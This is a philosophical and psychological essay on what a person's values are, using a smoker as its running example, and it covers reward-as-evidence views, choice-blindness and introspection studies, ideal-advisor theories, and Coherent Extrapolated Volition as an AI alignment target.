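Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward gives a person evidence about her values, which she can't inspect, and that she updates her beliefs about them in response as she would update any other belief. In their example, someone tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. She then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. When she hears that they are very healthy, she thinks better of them again without any new reward, because she already believes that health is valuable. Finally, she reflects that people have an inbuilt aversion to putting insects in their mouths. Her disgust may come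 from that aversion and reveal little about her values, so she partly discounts it.

Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Suppose the disgust has two possible causes, which are independent and each sufficient to produce it. She may have the inbuilt aversion, with a probability of 0.5, and she may disvalue escamoles, with a probability of 0.2. The probability of disgust is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Once she feels it, the probability that she disvalues the dish rises from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33. If she then learns that she has the aversion, the probability falls back to 0.2, because she would have felt disgusted anyway. Similarly, the smoker could reason that nicotine would make her crave cigarettes whatever she valued, so her craving is poor evidence that she values smoking.

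#### Is there anything to learn?

Byrnes objected that learning about something implies there is a fact about it and that the learner's beliefs gradually converge on that fact. He agreed that desires shift as people learn and think, but he didn't think they converge on a thing called "our values".

Wentworth and Lorell answer that they are describing how people reason, and that whether the reasoning refers to anything is a separate question. They imagine a program that is connected to a webcam but built to believe it is inside the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells. The program would keep trying to work out where the grid's moving patterns were, although there weren't any. People might similarly reason as if they had values to discover. Wentworth and Lorell add that some of a person's beliefs about her values may refer to something real while others don't.

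This answers the objection, but it leaves open whether the smoker's best guess is about anything real. One suggestion is that a person's values could be real in the same sense as an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple doesn't exist anywhere else, yet a viewer can learn about it and predict that a spot on its skin will still be there a moment later. Values could be real in this way if they were a consistent pattern in the person's rewards.

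Wentworth and Lorell say that if half of a screen showing an apple suddenly turned blue, a viewer would conclude that the signal had failed, not that the apple had changed. They think people can dismiss odd rewards in the same way. A reader objected that without a real apple, nothing makes one description correct. One person could call a smoker's pleasure in cigarettes a fault in her reward signal, while another could call it an expression of her values. The reply was that data often can't determine a quantity exactly. In a statistical model of a gas, for example, even someone who knew the velocity of every particle would remain slightly unsure of the temperature.

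The comparison isn't reassuring, because the remaining uncertainty about a room's air temperature is far too small to matter, whereas the two readings of the smoker's pleasure give opposite answers. The reply also allows for the possibility that two people with similar rewards could reach different conclusions about their values because their brains started from different assumptions. Those assumptions play much the same role as the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think any observer needs.

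Another reader denied that the people in these examples are learning about their values. On this reader's view, someone who is disappointed by a dish has learned about the dish, and someone who gives up a creed she held at fifteen has changed. Everyday speech supports both accounts, since people also often say that they used to care about something and no longer do.

A third reader imagined someone whose brain stopped producing rewards, but who could program them back in. She would presumably restore the ones that fitted her values, which suggests that she would still have values without rewards to ground them. A reply from Wentworth and Lorell's side compares this to a company that loses its database and rebuilds it from temporary copies. On this view, reward is still the normal source of her values, just as the database is still the normal source of the company's records. That seems reasonable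 for a short interruption, but it is less convincing if she lived for years on her remembered values, and perhaps revised them, before restoring any rewards.

#### Desires or values?

Byrnes also objects that the account picks out what people desire, not what they would call their values. Scratching an itchy nose is rewarding, but few people would say they value it. If someone is groaning in bed after her alarm and about to miss her train, he bets she would say that staying there doesn't accord with her values. In his view, people say they value something when both the thing and the idea of themselves pursuing it are motivating.

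He also tests a desire by asking whether he would accept its removal as a solution. He would be happy for an AI to stop his nose itching in the first place, but if he badly wanted children, he wouldn't accept losing that wish.

In reply, Wentworth counted scratching the nose as a minor value, but agreed that the idea of oneself doing something is central. If heroin is rewarding but the idea of oneself taking it is not, a person has reason to suspect that the reward from heroin is misleading. So he and Byrnes would probably both conclude that the smoker values health. Byrnes treats the smoker's dislike of being a smoker as part of what makes this true, while Wentworth treats it as evidence.

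### Explaining one's own choices

If a statement of value is an estimate, its accuracy depends on how well people can tell what is going on in their own minds. Much of psychologists' doubt about this ability comes from a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of the studies it describes, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when they explained their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour as an onlooker would, by appealing to common ideas about what makes people do things.

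This is evidence against treating people's explanations as observations of how they choose, but it is weaker evidence about their values. A shopper who said she chose the stockings for their softness was wrong about the cause of her choice, but she may well have been right that she cares about softness. The finding matters even less for definition and commitment, because neither requires people to know what caused their behaviour.

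#### Defending the opposite opinion

Experiments on choice blindness come closer to values. Researchers secretly replace what a person has chosen and then ask her to explain the choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which participants picked which of two female faces they found more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

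Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with moral opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether large-scale government monitoring of e-mail to combat crime and terrorism should be forbidden.

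A slip of paper, lightly glued to the first page, carried some of the statements. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions underneath, so that "forbidden" became "permitted". Their ratings stayed the same. The researchers then asked them to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now expressed the opposite of what they had originally said.

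Participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Raters who didn't know the original answers judged the participants' explanations. By the raters' agreed judgments, 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once.

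Many of these opinions had looked firm. The undetected reversals moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had given a stronger rating, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original answer was 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing reversals than others.

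If statements define values, these participants seem to have held opposite values within a few minutes. Byrnes's usage allows an exception for people who are confused, but applying it here would mean applying it to a great many ordinary people. Hall and colleagues argue against a similar explanation, that the opinions weren't real, because it would imply that about half the Swedish population has no articulated attitudes on the most visible moral issues of the day.

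The results also pose a problem for the view that people consult a stable inner attitude when they answer. If they did, defending the opposite position should have felt wrong. Hall and colleagues use this point against theories that base moral judgement on gut feeling.

But the participants weren't necessarily as thoughtless as this suggests. The sheet in front of them showed their own rating, and it is sensible to trust a written record over a memory of one answer among 12. An informed person can also see good arguments on both sides of the surveillance debate. It would be more troubling if people defended a reversed statement about whether they cared for their children, but the experiment didn't include anything like that.

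The findings fit the commitment view in one respect, because people who argue for a position may come to hold it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people sometimes like a rejected option more right after explaining why they "chose" it. Hall and colleagues speculate that some reversed opinions might have lasted if they hadn't revealed the trick, though they didn't test this. This isn't quite what Moran has in mind, however, because the participants were justifying a decision they thought they had already made more than they were making up their minds about surveillance.

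### Values without reasons

Most people who say that equality or honesty matters to them have rarely had to explain why. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that values are cultural truisms, beliefs that are widely shared and seldom questioned. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a systematic review, explains their reasoning. People absorb values from those around them, and they have no need to develop arguments for a shared value because nobody nearby is likely to challenge it. Having to give reasons should therefore unsettle the value, and the effect should be greatest for the most widely shared values.

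In the first of three experiments, Maio and Olson found that people's values changed after they analysed their reasons for holding them. In the second, this happened only when the researchers hadn't supplied supporting arguments. In the third, people's new ratings of their values predicted their related attitudes less well than their old ratings did, but only among high self-monitors, people who adjust how they present themselves to suit the situation.

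This means that asking "why?" can change the values being measured, if values are defined by what people say. If statements are instead treated as estimates of values, the third experiment suggests that a quick answer is sometimes the better estimate, at least from people who are skilled at saying what an occasion calls for. Under either view, the original values need not have been shallow. The smoker may have no argument ready for why her health matters and still judge equally well whether it does.

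Giving reasons can also strengthen a value, as the commitment view implies. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) had some participants come up with support for equality before reading a message attacking it. The message persuaded them less than it persuaded people who hadn't prepared a defence. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) tested whether thinking of reasons for a value makes people act on it more than a simple reminder does, and describe reasons as having a "motivating effect".

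#### Choosing a poster

Explaining their preferences can also lead people to choose things they will like less. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) asked students to evaluate posters and then let them take one home. According to Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), two posters showed paintings, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises, and three were humorous, including captioned photographs of cats. Half of the students first wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote why they had chosen their degree subject.

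Students in the comparison group rated the paintings at about 7 out of 9 and the humorous posters at about 4, and 95% of them took a painting. Those who had analysed their reasons tended to choose differently, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson and his colleagues' explanation is that it is much easier to put into words why a caption is funny than what is good about water lilies, so people who have to give reasons may give too much weight to the caption.

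The poster study is evidence against the idea that more introspection always produces a better estimate. It also suggests a limit to commitment, since the students' reasons influenced which poster they took but didn't make them happy with it. Still, satisfaction with a poster is only a modest test of what someone values, because people can value things that bring them little satisfaction, such as looking after a difficult relative.

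Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found a similar effect among 49 students judging strawberry jams. Those who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts about which brands were best. But disagreeing with an expert about jam doesn't make a student mistaken about what she likes. The poster study is better evidence about preferences because people later judged their own choices.

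### When people report accurately

The strongest recent evidence in favour of self-report concerns how people weigh the features of a choice. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared what people said about their choices with what the choices revealed, in five studies with 1,144 people. Participants in the main studies made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes. They then rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said what method they had used to decide.

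The method matters because the same attributes can lead to different choices. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and scores two homes on each from 0 to 1:

| | Size | Kitchen | Weighted total | Total if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.715 | 1.1 |
| Home B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.575 | 1.5 |

She chooses A if she uses the weights and B if she simplifies by counting both attributes equally. Other people simplify by looking at only one attribute. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone calculates a weighted total, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did. Earlier studies may therefore have marked people's reports as wrong because the researchers had the wrong model of how those people chose.

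With models that allowed for these shortcuts, the average correlation between the weights a person reported and those fitted to her choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell together perfectly. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. When people who relied on a single attribute were excluded, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were worse at reporting the method they used to choose. Between 35% and 47% identified it correctly, compared with the 17% that Morris and colleagues would expect from guessing.

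The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Senior faculty predicted 0.32.

Nisbett and Wilson could reply that the participants had worked out their weights from their own choices, as an onlooker might. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person, and paid these observers more if they judged the weights accurately. The observers did fairly well, but their correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants therefore seem to have known something about their choices that the observers couldn't see. This may have been direct awareness of how they were choosing, but Morris and colleagues acknowledge that it could also have been general self-knowledge, such as knowing that they had long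 disliked small homes.

This supports treating people's statements as fairly good estimates, at least of how they have just chosen. But the participants saw each attribute listed in a table, had little at stake and had no obvious reason to be embarrassed by their answers. None of these conditions holds when someone asks the smoker how much she cares about her health. Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues found nothing that reliably predicted it, not even people's own ratings of how introspective they were, so a person's confidence in her self-knowledge is a weak guide to its accuracy.

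#### From questionnaires to behaviour

Questionnaires cover broader values, such as security or achievement, over a longer period. Bardi and Goodwin cite several reviews for the claim that people's values guide their attitudes and behaviour, and many studies find correlations between the two. The answers therefore aren't just noise, which would neither predict anything nor stay stable over time. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that values people rate as highly important are much more stable over time than values they rate as less important, while personality traits show no such strong pattern.

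These findings fit the estimate view, on which a good questionnaire measures something lasting in a person, and the commitment view equally well. Someone who has declared that honesty matters most to her may behave honestly, and give the same answer next year, partly because she declared it. Correlations can't easily separate the two explanations. They are also weaker evidence when people report their own behaviour, because a person who wants to look honest can exaggerate both how much she values honesty and how often she tells the truth.

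Attitudes can also influence values. *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes* argues that people may appeal to values to justify attitudes they already hold, such as those on abortion or nuclear weapons, and may exaggerate how much another group's values differ from their own to excuse their prejudice. A man who dislikes his new neighbours might start citing tradition to justify his dislike. His stated value would then predict his attitude very well without having caused it.

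A correlation across people also reveals little about any one of them. Suppose smokers who rank health higher smoke somewhat less on average. One of these smokers could still rank health first and smoke more than most. The correlation wouldn't show whether she had misjudged her values or had judged them well but failed to act on them.

Researchers can also test a statement by offering people money to contradict it. In an experiment that Medical Xpress (2012) describes, participants could earn up to $100 per statement by signing a document that contradicted their beliefs. If a participant refused, the researchers classed the value as sacred to her. Brain imaging linked sacred values to regions that the researchers associate with judging right and wrong and with retrieving rules, but not to reward systems.

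The refusals fit the view that stating a value is a commitment, since people gave up money to avoid going back on their word. The imaging result is harder to reconcile with the idea that people learn their values from reward, but it doesn't refute it, because a value could begin with reward and later operate as a rule. Signing a document also doesn't bind anyone to act on it, so the test measures what people are willing to say more than what they are willing to do. The smoker, for example, might turn down $100 to sign "I don't care about my health" and still keep smoking.

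## Values defined by ideal reflection

What the smoker will sign depends on her knowledge. De Font-Reaulx's smoker, who approves of smoking because she falsely believes it barely affects her health, might turn down the same $100 rather than renounce cigarettes. Her refusal would be sincere and wholehearted, but a short talk with a doctor could change her mind.

Many philosophers therefore look past what a person endorses now to what she would endorse under better conditions. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives two reasons for not relying on actual desires. A woman may desperately want to marry her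 high-school sweetheart although the marriage would be doomed, so getting what she wants wouldn't benefit her. And someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, yet love it once he tries it.

Most of these theories define what is good for a person, which may differ from what she values. Sobel notes that their defenders have found it hard to say which informed desires are relevant to a person's own good, because people also want things for others. A theory that uses the same method to define a person's values can avoid this difficulty, since what she wants for her children also counts toward her values.

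### Five definitions

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive, or result from, a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy. The person represents the relevant facts to herself vividly, repeatedly and at the right moment, and sees which desires remain. Brandt summarizes the process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). Nobody tells her what to want, and according to Murphy (1999) she needs only established facts, not every truth.

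*Brandt's Instrumentalism* applies this to a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying of lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. If facts and logic can extinguish her desire to start smoking, she may avoid that fear. The effect on a smoker who is already addicted is less clear. She could picture her lungs after every lunch for a month and still crave a cigarette, because nicotine maintains the craving. If the craving survived, it would be as rational in Brandt's sense as her wish to quit.

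In his 1986 version, Peter Railton imagines an idealized counterpart, A+, of an actual person, A. A+ has A's character but also has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and makes no errors of reasoning. Railton asks A+ "what he would want his nonidealized self A to want" (quoted in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*), which may differ from what A+ wants for himself. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk to settle his stomach. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Similarly, the smoker's informed self would presumably want her to want to quit, whether or not thinking vividly about her lungs for a month would end the craving.

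David Lewis starts by counting something as a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing to be desiring to desire, and the ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, so his account relies less on knowledge and more on imagination. The smoker would imagine life with and without cigarettes as fully as she could, and see which she wanted to want. Medical statistics would matter only if they helped her imagine these lives. Lewis also asks who "we" are, and the answer determines whether one smoker's unusual reactions could make smoking a value.

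Michael Smith makes the ideal self rational as well as informed. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith 1989) analyses a right action as one the agent would desire to do if he deliberated by the principles of reason that correspond to moral principles. Smith (2009) later gave a more general account of desirability. When the smoker judges it desirable to quit in her circumstances, she believes she would want this for those circumstances if she were in a state not open to any rational criticism. Smith therefore expects reason to do more than supply facts and remove contradictions. It might require the smoker to care about other people's suffering even if nothing in her present desires led her to.

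#### Extrapolating a whole species

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies the idea to humanity as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety, wanted a goal that would be safe to give an extremely powerful AI. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his "volition". For humanity, he would work out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agreed.

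The condition about being the people we wish we were uses second-order desires. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that he in fact hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder isn't part of Fred's volition. The smoker's next cigarette wouldn't be part of her volition either, provided that her wish to be rid of the craving would last as she learned and thought more.

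Yudkowsky names three ways in which extrapolation can become unreliable:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is.
- **Muddle** is contradiction, as when the smoker would complain if she had a cigarette and complain if she didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self.

The strength and clarity of a wish affect how much it counts, so agreement isn't decided by majority vote. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one among 60%. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes prove too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

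Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later described the proposal more simply. The AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast and consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control, to the extent that most of them would want the same things. But Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering for someone else's good.

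### Why the ideal self has to give advice

Railton's phrase "want his nonidealized self to want" avoids a problem with the simpler definition of a person's good as whatever her ideal self would want. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 illustrate the problem with an example about going to the cinema. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the session times, but her fully informed self already knows them and so has no desire to look them up.

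Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy, a name that Robert Shope gave it in 1978. A theorist commits it by defining some fact about a person in terms of how things would be if she changed, when the change would itself remove or alter that fact. The simpler definition goes wrong for the smoker in several ways. Suppose that her ideal self knows everything relevant and has perfect self-control, and so isn't troubled by cravings:

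| | What her ideal self wants for herself | What her ideal self wants for the actual smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine patches | No, because she has no craving to treat | Yes |
| A lung scan | No, because she already knows the result | Yes |
| Coffee with the smokers at work | Yes, because she enjoys their company | Not for the first month |

The last row shows that copying an ideal self can do harm. In *Internal Reasons* (1995), Smith makes the same point with Watson's furious squash player. If she were fully rational, she would walk over and shake hands. But she is angry and may hit her opponent if she gets that close, so her fully rational self would advise her to leave the court. Smith calls copying the ideal self the example model and following its advice the advice model, and he defends the second.

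The advice model has its own problems. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that an informed self can't want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for her. Suppose the smoker's informed self knows that a slight ache in her shoulder comes from a tumour. The actual smoker has no reason to suspect this, so it would be irrational for her to want chemotherapy. Shemmer concludes that what the informed self can reasonably want for her depends on what it could reliably tell her.

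Railton's wording also counts desires that would merely be useful to have. If wanting to win a marathon would keep the smoker off cigarettes, her adviser might want her to want to win, even if winning would do nothing for her. The same problem arises with Frankfurt's therapist, who wants to feel a craving for the drug without valuing the drug. A defender could ask what the adviser would want the smoker to get, rather than what the adviser would want her to want, but then the definition would no longer describe what the smoker would endorse in her own motives.

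### Can one mind know every life?

Rosati (1995), who calls theories like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts, explains what full information is supposed to achieve. Once the ideal self knows what it would be like to live each of the lives open to the actual person, it will come to prefer one, or several that tie. This would provide a way to compare lives that otherwise seem incomparable, such as a life in music and a life in medicine. Both Connie Rosati and David Sobel, who wrote on the problem a year earlier, doubt that any adviser could have the necessary knowledge. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues roughly as follows:

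1. To judge which life is best for a person, her ideal self must know accurately what it would be like to live each one.
2. Some lives can be known in this way only by experiencing them.
3. Experiencing one life can make it impossible to experience another as someone would who had lived only that one.
4. So no single point of view contains accurate knowledge of all the lives.

Sobel's example for the third step is a first kiss. A person might have had any of several first kisses, but once she has had one, the others can't feel like first kisses to her. Similarly, the smoker could, at fourteen, have gone on to a life in which she never touched a cigarette. In that life she wouldn't think about cigarettes at all. She can't discover how this feels by quitting, because she would still remember smoking.

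A defender might have the ideal self live each life in turn, lose her memory of it afterward, and regain all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life isn't the same as having lived it, and that the process might drive her insane. Her opinions would also vary from one moment to the next, so a theorist would have to choose a moment or find some way to combine her verdicts. Finally, after experiencing much richer lives, she might see the actual smoker's life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and advise the smoker that she would be better off dead.

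Rosati argues that the adviser's character is also a problem. How a life feels depends on who is living it. A shy woman and an outgoing one would experience the same smoking break differently, and the smoker could become either. To know how both lives feel, an adviser would have to be shy and outgoing at once, which no one can be. Learning this much would also change a person, so the smoker may reasonably ask why she should defer to an adviser who started out as her but now has little in common with her.

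#### Replies

Muehlhauser and crazy88 answer part of this by asking less of coherent extrapolated volition. They treat it as a way for an AI to learn what people value, which needs only to be accurate enough, whereas a definition of value has to be right in every case. They suggest simulating many versions of the smoker, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and letting them vote and make deals like members of a parliament. No member has to remember every life, so none needs amnesia. They concede that no member could compare all the lives, that members chosen at random might include mad ones, and that detailed simulations might be people to whom we have moral obligations.

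A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* denies that the best judge of a life is always someone who has lived it. After years on heroin, the commenter would think heroin was a great idea, but doesn't want that future enthusiasm to count as a reason to supply the drug. This seems right about heroin, but it requires someone to decide which changes in a person are insights and which are damage. The smoker's informed self can't make that decision if we have to make it before we can construct her. The decision is another of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

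The same commenter suggests that the advice to die comes from a quirk in how people compare their situations. People typically feel losses 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as gains of the same size, and an adviser who compared the smoker's life with her own perfection would see all of it as a loss. An adviser without this quirk would judge that life by what the smoker could get out of it, and might suggest improving the smoker instead of killing her.

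The smoker can make many ordinary decisions without an adviser who knows every life she could lead. To compare the next few years with and without cigarettes, she can remember smoking and not smoking, and talk to people who have quit. Sobel and Rosati's arguments are a much more serious problem for a theory that defines her values as the verdict of a fully informed self, because there is no such verdict if a fully informed self is impossible.

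### Which picture of the facts?

Even if one mind could hold all the facts, someone would have to decide how to present them to it. David Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) raises this difficulty for cognitive psychotherapy, which assumes that there is an answer to what a person would want after representing the facts vividly. She can represent any fact in words, numbers or pictures, and more than one of these can be vivid. Each may affect her desires differently, and nothing in the fact itself makes one of them correct. There may therefore be no answer to what she would want that doesn't depend on how she represents the facts.

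Brandt's own example is a Harvard professor considering a job in Los Angeles. He is supposed to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy, and his answer might depend on whether he pictured the beach or the traffic. Similarly, suppose that 15 in every 100 smokers like ours will get lung cancer. Our smoker could read that 85 won't, or spend an afternoon watching a film about one of the 15, and neither would tell her anything false.

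One can't choose between them by asking which produces the better desire, since the theory was meant to define which desires are better. Vividness is no guide either. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined someone who realises so vividly what other people's insides are like that he can't bear to eat with them. His new aversion comes from true beliefs, but few people would conclude that meals with friends aren't worth having.

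Brandt could require her to represent the facts in every form, but he would then have to say how long she should spend on each and in what order, because both may affect the result. Lewis and Sobel give a better answer. They say the right representation is the one that matches what the thing would be like. Their answer favours a realistic impression of breathlessness over a table of lung function. But it doesn't help much with a risk that may never materialise, or with her children's grief after her death, which she will not be there to experience.

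### Why a subjectivist would idealise

Subjectivists hold that a person's attitudes make things valuable for her. David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that this leaves them with no good reason to prefer idealised attitudes to the ones she has. As Sobel reports it, the central argument is an analogy with a watch:

1. We normally improve a procedure to make it follow some fact more reliably. We charge a watch's battery so that its reading will match the time.
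2. This makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading made it noon, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong.
3. According to subjectivists, value does depend on our desires.
4. So they can't justify improving those desires in the way that we justify charging the battery.

Enoch considers two other justifications for idealising. The first is that idealised desires give more believable answers than actual ones. They do, but he thinks many possible theories could be made to fit our opinions, so a theory needs something else in its favour. The second is that people trust their desires more when they are well informed. Enoch explains this by saying that people believe, perhaps falsely, in values that exist independently of them, and think information helps them detect those values. He accepts that someone who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value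 may be able to justify idealising. Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories as revisions of this kind, so Enoch's argument applies to fewer theories than it first appears to.

Sobel's own answer borrows from Sidgwick, who wrote of a person with a "perfect forecast" of what getting the thing she desires would be like. If someone wants an option because she has a false picture of it, Sobel says, then in a sense she doesn't desire that option. He compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours and vary their order, so that toothpaste or the previous spoonful doesn't distort the taste. They want to get the facts right about how the ice creams taste, not about which one is good, and they aren't steering her towards a flavour they already know to be best.

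This answers the watch analogy. A subjectivist can idealise desires so that they respond to what their objects are really like, and still say that the desires create the value. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose the full-information condition to get the answers they wanted, because hardly anyone knows what a fully informed person would want. Enoch disagreed in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

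But the perfect forecast justifies only some of the features these theories give the ideal self. After years of smoking, our smoker knows what a cigarette after lunch is like, so her craving is for the cigarette as it really is. Information about the next twenty years may change what she wants overall without changing that craving. Sobel's reason for correcting ignorance doesn't explain why we should also give her perfect self-control, or make her more like the person she wishes to be. Justifying those changes requires explaining why her wish to quit deserves more authority than the craving, and the theories of endorsement already gave conflicting answers to that question.

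#### Staying close to the actual person

Enoch claims that subjectivists should start from actual desires because they want a person's good to suit her as she is. Robert Noggle describes the appeal of this idea in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, saying that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the aims of the person living it. Railton similarly wanted to avoid an "intolerably alienating" account of a person's good.

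Sobel thinks this supports informed desires at least as well. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and don't feel threatened by the preferences they will have once they know the restaurants. A theory that counts every actual desire, on the other hand, includes desires the person disowns. The smoker already feels alienated from her craving, so giving it full authority doesn't protect her from alienation.

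Donald Hubin avoids idealising people's basic aims by counting only their actual intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake, and using information to find the best means of satisfying them. If the smoker only ever wanted a calm afternoon, and cigarettes leave her more anxious, her desire for cigarettes doesn't count in its own right. But if she also wants the cigarette for itself, information about means can't discredit that desire. Enoch would still ask Hubin why some actual desires count and others don't.

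### Does endorsement make something valuable?

The smoker's informed self might want her to quit because quitting is good for her, or quitting might be good for her because her informed self wants it. Socrates raises an older version of this problem in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. *Against Utilitarianism* quotes a passage in which Enoch points out that motivation might necessarily follow independent truths about reasons without creating them. Two philosophers could then agree that the smoker's informed self would want her to quit and that quitting is good for her, but still disagree about which fact explains the other.

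Their disagreement is easier to see when ideal reflection has a terrible result. Gibbard's example is an ideally coherent Caligula, an imaginary emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the facts, including exactly how it feels to be one of his victims. He reasons perfectly and has no wish to be different.

A subjectivist who relies on ideal desires has to say that torture is valuable for Caligula. This doesn't mean that anyone should let him do it, since his victims' values and ours count against it. Nor does it mean that real sadists are right by their own standards, because most also want love, respect or peace of mind, and may be misinformed about how to get them. Still, many people think that Caligula would be wrong about what is worth doing, and under this theory they can say so only from their own point of view.

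#### Is cruelty irrational?

Smith hopes to show that Caligula isn't fully rational. Nearly everyone accepts that reason requires people to desire the means to their ends. Smith compares this requirement with a principle of limited altruism: if a person can relieve someone's pain by some action, that action is desirable unless other considerations outweigh it. If the principle is valid, Caligula makes a mistake in reasoning when he sees a man in pain and finds nothing desirable in helping him.

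Simon Blackburn called the hope of proving nasty people unreasonable the "holy grail" of moral philosophy, and thought that some people are simply cruel or selfish. Smith replies that cruelty is itself a failure to respond to good reasons. Lewis doubted that much is gained by relabelling a disposition to value the right things as part of rationality. Smith has shown what form the answer would take, but this is no evidence that the principle of limited altruism is a principle of reason. He admits that if no such principle is valid, judgements that an action is right are, strictly speaking, false, although we might then adopt a relativistic idea of rightness.

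#### Constructivism

Constructivists hold that truths about value follow from the standpoint of someone who already values things. In Sharon Street's version, valuing something comes with its own standards. A smoker who claims to value her health above everything and knows that she must quit to protect it, but sees no reason at all to quit, has misunderstood what it is to value something. Street can therefore say that the smoker is mistaken by a standard that comes from the smoker's own values. This also gives Street an answer to Enoch, because the standard is part of valuing itself and doesn't require an independent fact for the smoker's attitudes to match.

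Street, a Humean constructivist, thinks that valuing does not by itself commit anyone to particular values, so if Caligula's standpoint is coherent and contains nothing that counts against torture, he has reason to torture people. She accepts this conclusion, but argues that we find it shocking partly because we imagine an ordinary man. Anyone who fit the description would have to lack nearly all human attachments and sympathies, and would seem more like a dangerous alien than a person who had failed to notice something.

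Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, thinks that anyone who values anything is committed to more. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly like this:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons that they can endorse.
2. They get these reasons from how they think of themselves, for example as a mother, a teacher or an emperor.
3. Such a role gives someone reasons only because, as a human being, she needs reasons to act at all. By treating those reasons as real, she implicitly values her own humanity.
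4. Reasons aren't private. If her humanity gives other people reasons, then theirs gives reasons to her.

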